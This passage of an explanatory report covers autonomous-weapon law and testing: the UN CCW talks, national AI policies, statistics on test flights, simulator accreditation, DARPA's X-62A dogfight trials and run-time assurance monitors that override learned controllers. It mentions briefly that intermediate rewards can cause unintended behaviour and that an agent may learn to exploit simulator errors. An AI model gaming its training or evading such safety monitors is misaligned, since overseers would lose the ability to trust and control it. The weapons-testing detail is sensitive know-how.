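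This wording could also widen the scope of legal review. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, considers a network in which one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and a third node attacks. The combination can change from one strike to the next. Sensors and analytical software that are not weapons might then need Article 36 review because they could supply data to an autonomous weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended this. If they did, a reviewer would need test data on the whole network, including combinations that nobody had assembled before the war.

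Drafters had particular trouble with four words: predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In ordinary use, a predictable weapon is one whose behaviour people can anticipate, and a reliable one performs its task consistently. A weapon is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what led to an attack, for example from logs. It is explainable if someone can say why it attacked. Testers can estimate reliability by counting failures, but they have no comparable standard measure of explainability.

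The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, contained none of the four words. It did prohibit using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also recommended legal reviews, testing that included realistic simulations, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Weapons were not to significantly change their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation.

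In January 2026, some participants complained that the draft had lost language on predictability, traceability and reliability that states had agreed earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the experts to restore that language and cautioned against relying on "realistic simulations" for testing.

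The words returned in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons function. The draft also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". This was stronger than the December wording because a simulation can be realistic and still cover only one kind of terrain or weather.

Some governments objected that the four words were not agreed terms in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. On 3 September, the day before the group finished, in den Bosch kept the words in a revised draft but added text to clarify what they required, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair also made a small change to the same paragraph, so that states would no longer have to ensure an understanding of the weapon,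 but only ensure that it "can be understood". A state could meet this weaker requirement by supplying good manuals and training, even if a particular officer had not absorbed them.

It is unclear how much of this survived the last night of negotiation. When the chair, in den Bosch, presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances, but did not mention the four words. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also concluded that the final report did not reflect all the progress made,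 but considered the text sufficient to start negotiations. It is safer to treat the paragraph on the four words as a draft that many states supported than as an agreed standard.

Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that could not comply with the law of war. In den Bosch removed the corresponding paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The paragraph would have applied the law of war from the manufacturing stage, well before a weapon reached a battlefield.

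### The Red Cross and its opponents

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the prohibition on weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC connects this prohibition to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, reasoning that a commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will strike cannot direct it at a military objective or limit the harm to civilians.

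The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects, not every detail of its behaviour. A munition that took an unpredictable route might still be acceptable if it stayed within a marked area and attacked only tanks. One that misidentified vehicles in unexpected ways might not be, even if its route were predictable. To apply the rule, a state would need evidence about such errors, so the ICRC treats realistic testing as essential.

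The ICRC also wants two limits that go beyond the draft. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat where they would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a munition arrives.

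These limits would reduce how much testers have to prove. A tank remains a military object and its appearance changes little, although its crew might surrender. Whether a bus is a lawful target depends on its current use, which a camera may be unable to detect. However, the limits would also prevent an army from using autonomous weapons against opponents in pickup trucks.

Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for more limits. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

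Turkey joined the consensus in September with a long list of reservations. Its delegate said that the text created no new legal obligations, that legal reviews depended on each state's own duties, and that references to human control did not set standards beyond existing law. The delegate also rejected any reading that would require states or companies to share source code or training data.

The opponents are right that distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, whether or not it uses AI. A state that fields a munition knowing that it attacks buses cannot use the lack of a special treaty as an excuse. But existing law does not specify what a state must find out before it fields the munition. A government could run a few trials in good weather, conduct an Article 36 review and report that it had complied. Testing rules would address that gap even if they added no new prohibition.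 Turkey's concern about source code is easier to meet, since a government can keep the code from other countries while its own reviewers examine it.

### The November review conference

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their text and decide how to continue. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the conference to start negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

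The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST reported that opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a stronger result.

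Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much this achieved. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Geneva text does not bind any government, so it changes nothing for a developer seeking approval for a weapon in 2027, and Article 36 applies as before.

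### Britain, NATO and China

Britain has the most detailed published rules of the three. As a party to Additional Protocol I, it must review new weapons. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank, carry out the reviews. Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The ministry published its first part in November 2024. The first part of a JSP gives direction that defence staff must follow, and the second gives guidance.

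JSP 936 turns five ethical principles from 2022 into instructions for project teams. Two of the principles bear directly on testing and interpretability, requiring that AI systems be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and that the relevant people appropriately understand the systems and their outputs. Teams must assess ethical risks and plan verification and validation across the system's life. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who answers for compliance, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

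Unlike US Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 covers military AI in general, including a separate planning tool that recommends targets. But it is an internal policy, which the UK Ministry of Defence can amend without a vote in Parliament. Like the US rules, it leaves numerical pass marks to individual projects.

NATO's main text on AI sets out six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO members adopted them in 2021 and kept them in a revised AI strategy in 2024. Under the reliability principle, AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. In the revised strategy, NATO also aims to build a shared system for testing and validation, as Callahan describes. But NATO does not approve its members' weapons, and a member that ignored the principles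 would face political criticism rather than a legal penalty.

Three of the four words disputed in Geneva (reliability, traceability and explainability) are already on NATO's list of principles. The United States and Turkey are both NATO members, so governments that resist binding rules have accepted these three words as policy. The disagreement in Geneva is largely about whether the words should carry legal weight, and who would then decide what they mean.

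China has joined Additional Protocol I and must therefore conduct Article 36 reviews, but it has published little about how it does so. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon would have five characteristics: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, a ban would cover almost nothing. For example, a munition that its operator could recall would be exempt, even if it often confused buses with tanks.

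The working paper states a diplomatic position and is not binding, even on the Chinese military. Separate, binding regulations on testing took effect in China in February 2022. They set up performance tests, operational tests and assessments of equipment in service. China has released only summaries of these regulations, so outsiders cannot tell what they require of a learned controller. At the September meeting, China supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and called for a mandate acceptable to all parties.

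| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | States that have joined Additional Protocol I | A decision on whether use would be lawful, with no testing standard |
| Britain's JSP 936, Part 1 | Ministry of Defence staff, and suppliers through contracts | Verification and validation across the system's life |
| NATO's six principles | Nobody legally, but members have made a political commitment | Testing within well-defined uses |
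| China's 2022 working paper | Nobody | No testing procedure |
| China's 2022 test regulations | The Chinese military | Performance, operational and in-service tests, with details for AI unpublished |
| The September 2026 UN text | Nobody | Governments may develop it into a binding or voluntary instrument by 2028 |

### Can legal review go faster?

Engineers can retrain a model on new battlefield data faster than testers and lawyers can check the result. Wood and Hamilton argue that this makes traditional reviews burdensome at best and strategically disastrous at worst. When a review begins only once a weapon is ready to deploy, officials struggle to keep up with the technology. If they find a defect, engineers may have to redo every version built on the faulty one.

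Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, rather than simply cutting the reviews. Companies could choose when to ask for advice, and the advisers would have no oversight power. Review would run alongside development instead of starting at the end. The same work would support the law-of-war review, the Pentagon's senior review, and testing, since all three draw on the same evidence.

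For the munition that searches for troop carriers, an adviser might notice in the third month that nobody had planned flights at dusk or trials with armoured ambulances. The company could add them while it still had aircraft and a test range available. Without that advice, the reviewing lawyer might discover the gap two years later and send the munition back. The adviser could also ensure that testers recorded attacks on civilian vehicles separately from missed targets, so the lawyer would not have to ask for the data again.

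But the legal adviser cannot supply the missing results. Someone still has to fly the munition past 200 civilian vehicles in dust and count the mistakes. Wood and Hamilton acknowledge that bureaucratic reform cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing machine-learning systems quickly. Their account suggests this is because small changes to the training data can significantly change a model's behaviour, so results from one version may not hold for the next. If engineers retrain the munition every month and the dusk trials take six weeks, the adviser will always have evidence about an older version.

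The scheme is also voluntary, and a company under pressure to deliver has the most reason to avoid an adviser when it suspects that a test will go badly. Embedded advice could therefore save the most time for firms that already want to test thoroughly, while other firms could carry on much as before. To rely on the scheme, a military would need to require certain trials in the contract and leave the final legal decision to a lawyer outside the firm. It could then shorten the wait between the last trial and the decision, but could not safely skip the trials.

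## How much testing would be enough?

The US directive, the British policy and the Geneva drafts all leave open how many trials a combat agent needs. Statistics can supply a number, but only after officials decide the highest failure rate they will accept and how confident they want to be that the true rate is lower.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a munition attacks the wrong object with probability *p* on each flight, and the result of one flight has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* flights without a mistake is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers often ask for 95 percent confidence, which means that a munition with a failure rate right at the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. They therefore need enough flights to satisfy:

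(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the minimum number of clean flights:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

A limit of 1 percent requires 299 flights without a failure, and a limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. The number is about 3/*p*, where *p* is the permitted failure rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth requires ten times as many flights. The hypothetical radar-hunting munition that flew 300 times without diving on a truck would support a limit of just under 1 percent, which is better than the 2 percent in its assurance case, provided that the test range resembled the region where it would be used.

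A single mistake raises the requirement considerably. The testers must then add the chance of exactly one mistake to the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

At the 1 percent limit, allowing one mistake takes 473 flights, and allowing two takes 628. Testers have to decide how many mistakes to allow before they start. If they plan 299 flights and extend the series to 473 only after seeing a mistake, a bad munition's probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent, because it gets a second chance to pass.

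The test can also fail munitions that meet the requirement. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a mistake. Even one with a rate of 0.1 percent would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants to be confident of passing therefore needs a munition far better than the requirement, or a longer test that allows some mistakes.

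This argument predates learned controllers. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, applied it to aircraft software that was required to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* approximation, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. They concluded that testing alone could not establish such rates. Nobody expects a munition to be that reliable, so the amount of testing required for combat agents is less impractical, but a munition meets far more varied conditions than an airliner's flight controls do.

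### Six hundred combinations

Those 299 flights support a claim only about the average across the conditions the testers flew in. In 2025 the Pentagon published three nonbinding guidebooks for developmental testers that deal with this problem.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists some of the conditions that can vary, including sun angle, snow, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions. It estimates that the number of combinations "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions". An autonomous system can't rely on a human pilot to notice most of these conditions and adjust, so testers must also examine whether it can do so itself. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible"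 for many AI components.

Even a coarse division of the operating envelope would require a large number of test flights. Suppose testers distinguish 5 kinds of weather, 4 kinds of terrain, 6 types of target and 5 countermeasures, such as smoke or decoys. That makes 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 600 combinations. To show a failure rate below 1 percent in each one, they would need 600 × 299 = 179,400 flights without a failure, which would take almost 25 years at 20 flights a day.

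Even a very good munition would not pass. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent in every combination, it would fail at least once in about 155 of the 600, and the testers would have to fly more tests in each of those.

The testers could instead pick 299 flights at random from all 600 combinations. This is affordable, but it can miss a serious fault. A munition might always attack the wrong vehicle in one combination, such as when it looks for a troop carrier in a snowy town through smoke, and never make a mistake otherwise. Its average failure rate would be 1 in 600, or 0.17 percent. It would have about a 61 percent chance of passing, and an official could truthfully report that its failure rate is below 1 percent.

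### Fewer runs by design

Testers can cover many combinations of conditions with fewer flights if they choose the flights carefully. One method, pairwise coverage, requires every pair of conditions to occur together in at least one flight. The example has 149 such pairs, including snow with smoke and snow with a town. Each flight combines four conditions, so it covers six pairs. The testers need at least 30 flights, because the 6 target types and 5 countermeasures form 30 pairs and each flight can cover only one of them. A list of 30 flights that covers all 149 pairs does exist.

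Pairwise coverage is a form of combinatorial testing, which Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists among the methods operational testers can use. It works well for finding faults that two conditions cause together. If the munition always confuses buses with troop carriers in fog, one of the 30 flights should reveal it.

But 30 flights give much weaker evidence than 179,400 would. If all 30 are clean, they show only that the average failure rate is below about 9.5 percent. They include at most 120 of the 490 possible sets of three conditions, so they would probably miss the fault that appears only when snow, a town and smoke are combined. They would also usually miss a fault that appears in only one out of five flights with a particular pair of conditions, because most pairs occur only once or twice.

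In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions in a planned pattern and fit a statistical model that estimates the effect of each. For instance, five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, but the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes a standard design that needs only 16 runs. This design works because every run supplies information about all five conditions, so testers don't need a separate set of runs for each.

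In the munition example, a model that adds up the separate effects of weather, terrain, target and countermeasure has 17 quantities, and estimating them takes at least 17 flights. If the model also allows every pair of factors to interact, so that the effect of smoke can depend on the weather, for example, it has 112 quantities and estimating them takes at least 112 flights. Testers would want more flights than these minimums to separate real effects from chance.

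Designed experiments need the fewest trials when testers measure a quantity instead of counting rare mistakes. In the guidebook's example, a new missile counts as an improvement only if it lands at least 5 metres closer to its target on average, and individual miss distances have a standard deviation of 10 metres. By a standard calculation, about 64 shots with each type of missile would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The chance of detecting a real effect is called power, and the guidebook tells testers to weigh it against confidence and cost.

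The model predicts performance in untested conditions by assuming that it follows a fairly simple pattern. Physics often justifies this assumption for a missile's miss distance, but there may be no such justification for a learned controller. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that extreme errors are not unusual in machine-learning models, especially for inputs far from the centre of the data used to develop them. Testers running a designed experiment might correctly find that dust reduces detection range by a fifth and still miss a paint scheme that makes the munition attack an ambulance.

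The Department of Defense also recommends sequential testing for autonomous systems, in which each round of trials builds on the results of the last. If the first 30 flights suggest trouble in fog, the next 100 can concentrate on fog. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it makes a failure rate harder to calculate, because testers who seek out difficult conditions will see more mistakes than a typical user would.

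### When most objects are not targets

In the valley with 2,000 civilian vehicles, more than half of the vehicles that the model marked were civilian. When targets are rarer still, even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent can be too high. Suppose a munition searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It detects 95 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of everything else:

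| | Objects | Marked as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10 | 9.5 |
| Other objects | 990 | 9.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19.4 |

On average, slightly more than half of the objects the munition marks are not targets, yet it classifies about 99 percent of all objects correctly. A munition that never marked anything would do as well, because it would misclassify only the 10 targets and be right about the other 990 objects. The AI guidebook gives a similar example of a useless model that is almost perfectly accurate because it always predicts that no terrorist attack is coming.

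Testers also need more trials when targets are rare. If a commander wants at least nine in ten marked objects to be real targets, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need 2,995 encounters with objects that aren't targets and no false alarms, compared with 299 for the original 1 percent.

Testers need fewer flights than encounters, since a munition may pass dozens of vehicles in one search. But they learn little more from 30 encounters with the same parked bus on the same afternoon than from one. The required false-alarm rate also depends on where the munition is used. In an area with 10 targets among 100 objects, a rate of 1 percent would be good enough, because the munition would wrongly mark only about 0.9 of the 90 other objects on average. A tester therefore cannot set the pass mark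 without estimating how many civilian objects will be near the targets.

### What a simulator can add

Simulators make large numbers of trials practical, including trials in conditions too rare or dangerous to stage. Testers can run the agent's actual software in a simulated world and repeat an encounter, changing one detail at a time to find out which one caused a mistake.

For simulations that always give the same result for the same inputs, the simulation guidebook suggests starting with ten runs for each continuous variable, multiplied by the number of combinations of categories. With three continuous variables (speed, altitude and sun angle) and 600 combinations of categories, the munition example would start with 10 × 3 × 600 = 18,000 runs. If each run represents a 40-minute search and the software works only in real time, the runs would take 500 days on one computer or five days on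 a hundred. The Department of Defense mentions real-time software as a practical obstacle, because much of the value of simulation comes from running faster than real time.

Simulated trials measure how often a weapon fails in the simulator. That rate is evidence about the real weapon only if someone has checked how closely the simulator matches it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) contains the binding rules on this for operational and live-fire tests. A simulator needs accreditation, an official decision that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accreditation for studying a munition's flight path would not cover studying how the munition recognises vehicles.

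Testers first state what the simulator is for. They then choose what to measure, such as the distance at which the munition first detects a vehicle, and list the conditions that could affect it. They decide in advance how large a difference between simulated and real results they will tolerate, and work out how many live flights they need to detect a larger one. They then fly the munition under conditions that match the simulated ones and compare the results. Developers can use the live data to improve the simulator, but nobody may validate it on data used to build or improve it.

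With too few live flights, a poor simulator can look accurate. Suppose the simulator gives a mistake rate of 1 percent per flight in fog, but the true rate is 5 percent. Ten real flights would pass without a mistake about 60 percent of the time, and the testers would then see no conflict with the simulator. They would need far more flights to detect the difference. With a lot of data, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the Department of Defense advises programmes to consider which differences matter in practice and to size the test accordingly.

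Rare failures are the hardest to validate. A million simulated flights could measure the simulator's own failure rate almost exactly. But if the live flights cannot rule out a real rate 1 percentage point higher, testers still cannot claim that the munition fails less than 1 percent of the time. Reducing that uncertainty by direct comparison takes hundreds or thousands of live flights, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. The guidebook suggests validating specific measures, such as detection range, instead of overall mission success. This is more practical, but testers must still argue that a simulator that predicts detection range accurately will also predict rare mistakes accurately.

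Manual 5000.102 requires testers to plan live trials so that they extrapolate as little as possible, and to quantify the uncertainty in the results. If part of the envelope has no live data, testers must report that the simulated results there are limited, and the gap may prevent accreditation. The manual allows extrapolation from physical laws and other well-established knowledge. Physics can predict how a wing behaves in thinner air, but no comparable law predicts whether a network will recognise a truck under an unfamiliar camouflage net. Testers can check more directly how well behaviour carries over from the simulator by flying learned controllers on real aircraft, such as the X-62A test jet.

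The autonomy guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much. It says government-owned simulators are preferable, so that the developer's goals do not bias the results. A contractor who trains and tests an agent in the same simulator could miss errors in the simulator that the agent has learned to exploit.

Testers can also combine simulated and live results formally. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, report developing Bayesian methods that combine contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational results. Bayesian statistics starts with an estimate based on earlier evidence and updates it as new data arrive. If officials judged a set of simulations to be worth 150 clean flights, they could reach the 1 percent standard with about 150 real ones instead of 299. The result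 depends on that judgment, and officials who are short of time have a reason to choose a generous figure.

### Conditions an enemy chooses

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of use. Neither is likely to hold in war.

Flights on the same day share the same weather, range and crew, so their results tend to be similar. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. For 300 flights spread over 10 days, with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the flights count as only about 44 independent ones. If none failed, they would show a failure rate below about 6.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for 300 independent flights. Spreading the same flights over 60 days and several ranges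 would make them count as many more independent flights.

Representativeness is harder to repair, because a failure rate is an average that depends on how often each condition occurs:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₆₀₀*p*₆₀₀

Each *p* on the right is the failure rate in one combination of conditions, and each *w* is the share of flights flown in that combination. Testers set these shares on a range, but in war the enemy sets many of them. The munition that fails only in a snowy town with smoke has an average failure rate of 0.17 percent if all combinations are equally common. An opponent who discovers the fault can raise that rate to 100 percent by waiting for snow, moving into a town and lighting smoke pots. The original test result was correct, but only for a mix of conditions that the opponent has since changed.

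An enemy who searches for a combat agent's weaknesses will make the conditions it handles worst more common. A self-driving car does not face this problem with rain, which does not become more frequent because the car handles it badly. When testing a combat agent against countermeasures, the worst result therefore matters more than the average.

Running more tests under known conditions would not solve the problem. The Department of Defense distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more trials, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Its example of knowledge uncertainty is a foreign weapon whose performance is unknown because intelligence is limited. Testers can simulate future threats, but the Department acknowledges in its guidebook that these scenarios include a lot of expert supposition. Any countermeasure the experts have not thought of will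 be missing from both range tests and simulations.

A military can reduce the work by approving the weapon for fewer conditions. Suppose the service allows launches only in clear weather or light rain, only over desert, and only against two types of vehicle. With all five countermeasures, that leaves 2 × 1 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations, or 5,980 clean flights at the 1 percent level. At 20 flights a day, this would take about ten months, which is expensive but possible. The service can't shorten the list of countermeasures in the same way, because the enemy chooses which ones to use. If the enemy introduces a sixth during the war, none of the 5,980 flights will have tested the weapon against it.

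## How has a learned combat pilot been tested in real flight?

The best-documented tests of a learned combat pilot come from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. Agents that had learned to dogfight in a simulator took control of a fighter jet in December 2022, and nine months later they flew it against a crewed F-16. The flights showed that test pilots could fly safely with unproven agents. Officials have published much less about how well the agents fought.

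### The 2020 contest

Before any agent flew a real aircraft, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that ended in August 2020. Eight teams entered agents that flew a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to aim a gun at the other's aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied the simulator and some of the opponents.

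*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL's strongest agent learned through self-play. The software kept a library of the agent's earlier versions. The newest version fought them, meeting the skilled ones most often, until it won a set share of its fights. It then joined the library, and a new version began training. The engineers started the agent on easier tasks and moved it towards the full dogfight as it improved.

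An untrained agent might never aim its gun at an opponent and so never earn a reward to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, therefore added intermediate rewards based on expert knowledge of dogfighting. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report that the team trained three networks for different parts of a fight and a fourth to choose between them. DeMay and colleagues warn that intermediate rewards can encourage unintended behaviour.

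The winning agent, built by a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, who flew in a virtual-reality headset, had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Most of the fights ended quickly because the agent aimed accurately during the first head-on pass. Five straight wins are limited evidence of the agent's advantage even over this one pilot, since an agent with a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in 20.

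The simulator also made the task easier than a real fight by giving agents the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. A real aircraft has to estimate these from its sensors, which can lose track of an opponent or be deceived. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

Shooting was simplified too. An agent inflicted damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

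(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

The agent therefore did twice as much damage per second at 500 feet as at 1,750 feet, and it did not have to allow for the flight time of bullets. According to Defense News (2024), it had also not yet learned the training rules that human pilots follow or the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. It could win by flying in ways that no test pilot would allow in real flight.

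### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test experimental control software. ACE had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first, but skipped that phase and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In early December 2022, agents from four developers flew the jet over several days against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. A safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not specify.

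In *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer at Shield AI, one of the developers, describes three stages of testing: in a simulator, with the software connected to real aircraft hardware, and in supervised flight. To be judged ready to fly, an agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90 percent of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones. The engineers also measured how smoothly it used the controls and how accurately it aimed. In flight, it had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

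These thresholds are more specific than anything in Directive 3000.09, but they measure success against opponents the developer chose. Shield AI also found that simulation did not match flight exactly. On early flights, pilots noticed the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and engineers added this constraint to its training. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety on later flights.

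By September 2023, the X-62A was ready to fly against a crewed F-16. Over two weeks, the agents flew defensively at first, so that testers could gain confidence in their safety, and then attacked. Some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage. In nose-to-nose passes, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). They loaded some changes from laptops beside the aircraft and others after take-off, and the two pilots on board switched between agents in the air to compare them.

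Sources disagree about whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. Defense News dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, which would include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before them. Either way, no single agent flew all 21. Even 21 clean flights by one unchanged agent would only have supported a failure rate below about 13 percent, so the programme could not rely on the agents' flight record for safety.

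### What officials published

The Air Force and DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, seven months after they took place. Hefron and the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, said the agents had performed well but declined to give the win-loss results, which Hefron said were classified. The only public score is from the simulated contest, in which the agent had perfect information.

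Officials were more open about safety. Kohler reports that during the dogfights the pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over at all. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says that when the agents moved to a real aircraft, many of the novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation led test pilots to shut the AI off and end the test.

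The two accounts may describe different flights, since Wallin is talking about the early flights and Kohler only about the dogfights. Pilots may also have switched off an agent as a precaution and not counted this as having to take over. A log of every disengagement, with its cause and the software version, would settle the question and be more useful to a reviewer than the statement that nobody had to intervene.

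On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat of the X-62A while agents manoeuvred it. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. The flight showed officials' confidence in the arrangement but added little evidence about combat.

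The tests also left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, face a contested environment or fight uncooperative adversaries. An opponent in a test follows agreed safety rules and has no reason to jam a radar or hide its best tactics. The Air Force has since awarded Raytheon a contract to fit the X-62A with a radar, which should allow more realistic tests of what an agent can perceive.

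### Run-time assurance

The Test Pilot School could fly unproven agents because other software limited what they could do to the aircraft. In this method, called run-time assurance, a simpler, separately checked program overrides a learned controller when the controller is about to break a safety limit. It consists of a monitor, a rule for when to intervene, and a fallback controller.

Suppose the limit is a floor of 10,000 feet. The fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up, as the automatic ground-collision system on F-16s does. The monitor has to work out how much height this would take. If the aircraft dives at an angle *γ* and a constant speed *V*, and pulls up with a load of *n* times gravity (*g*), it loses:

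(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)]

At 800 feet per second (about 545 miles per hour) and a load of 4 *g*, recovering from a 30-degree dive takes about 870 feet, and from a 60-degree dive about 3,060 feet. The agent therefore keeps control until the switching rule gives it to the fallback, which must happen by 10,870 feet in the shallower dive and 13,060 feet in the steeper one, plus a margin for rolling level and for errors.

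Engineers only have to check the altimeter, the calculation and the pull-up, which they can do by ordinary methods without knowing why the agent dived. They can retrain the agent without repeating those checks, as long as the aircraft and the fallback stay the same. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this kind of protection with letting it update agents and fly them again within hours.

The X-62A's safety system dates from the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilises the jet and gives control to a human pilot, according to The Air Current. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the publication that after a trip, things still look bad at first and then slowly get better. He said that because of this system, no test point was riskier than normal F-16 flying.

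A sudden handover ends the manoeuvre, which is a disadvantage for an aircraft that needs to fight close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler rule on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. From this it calculates a safety margin *h*, and then mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

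command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × fallback, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

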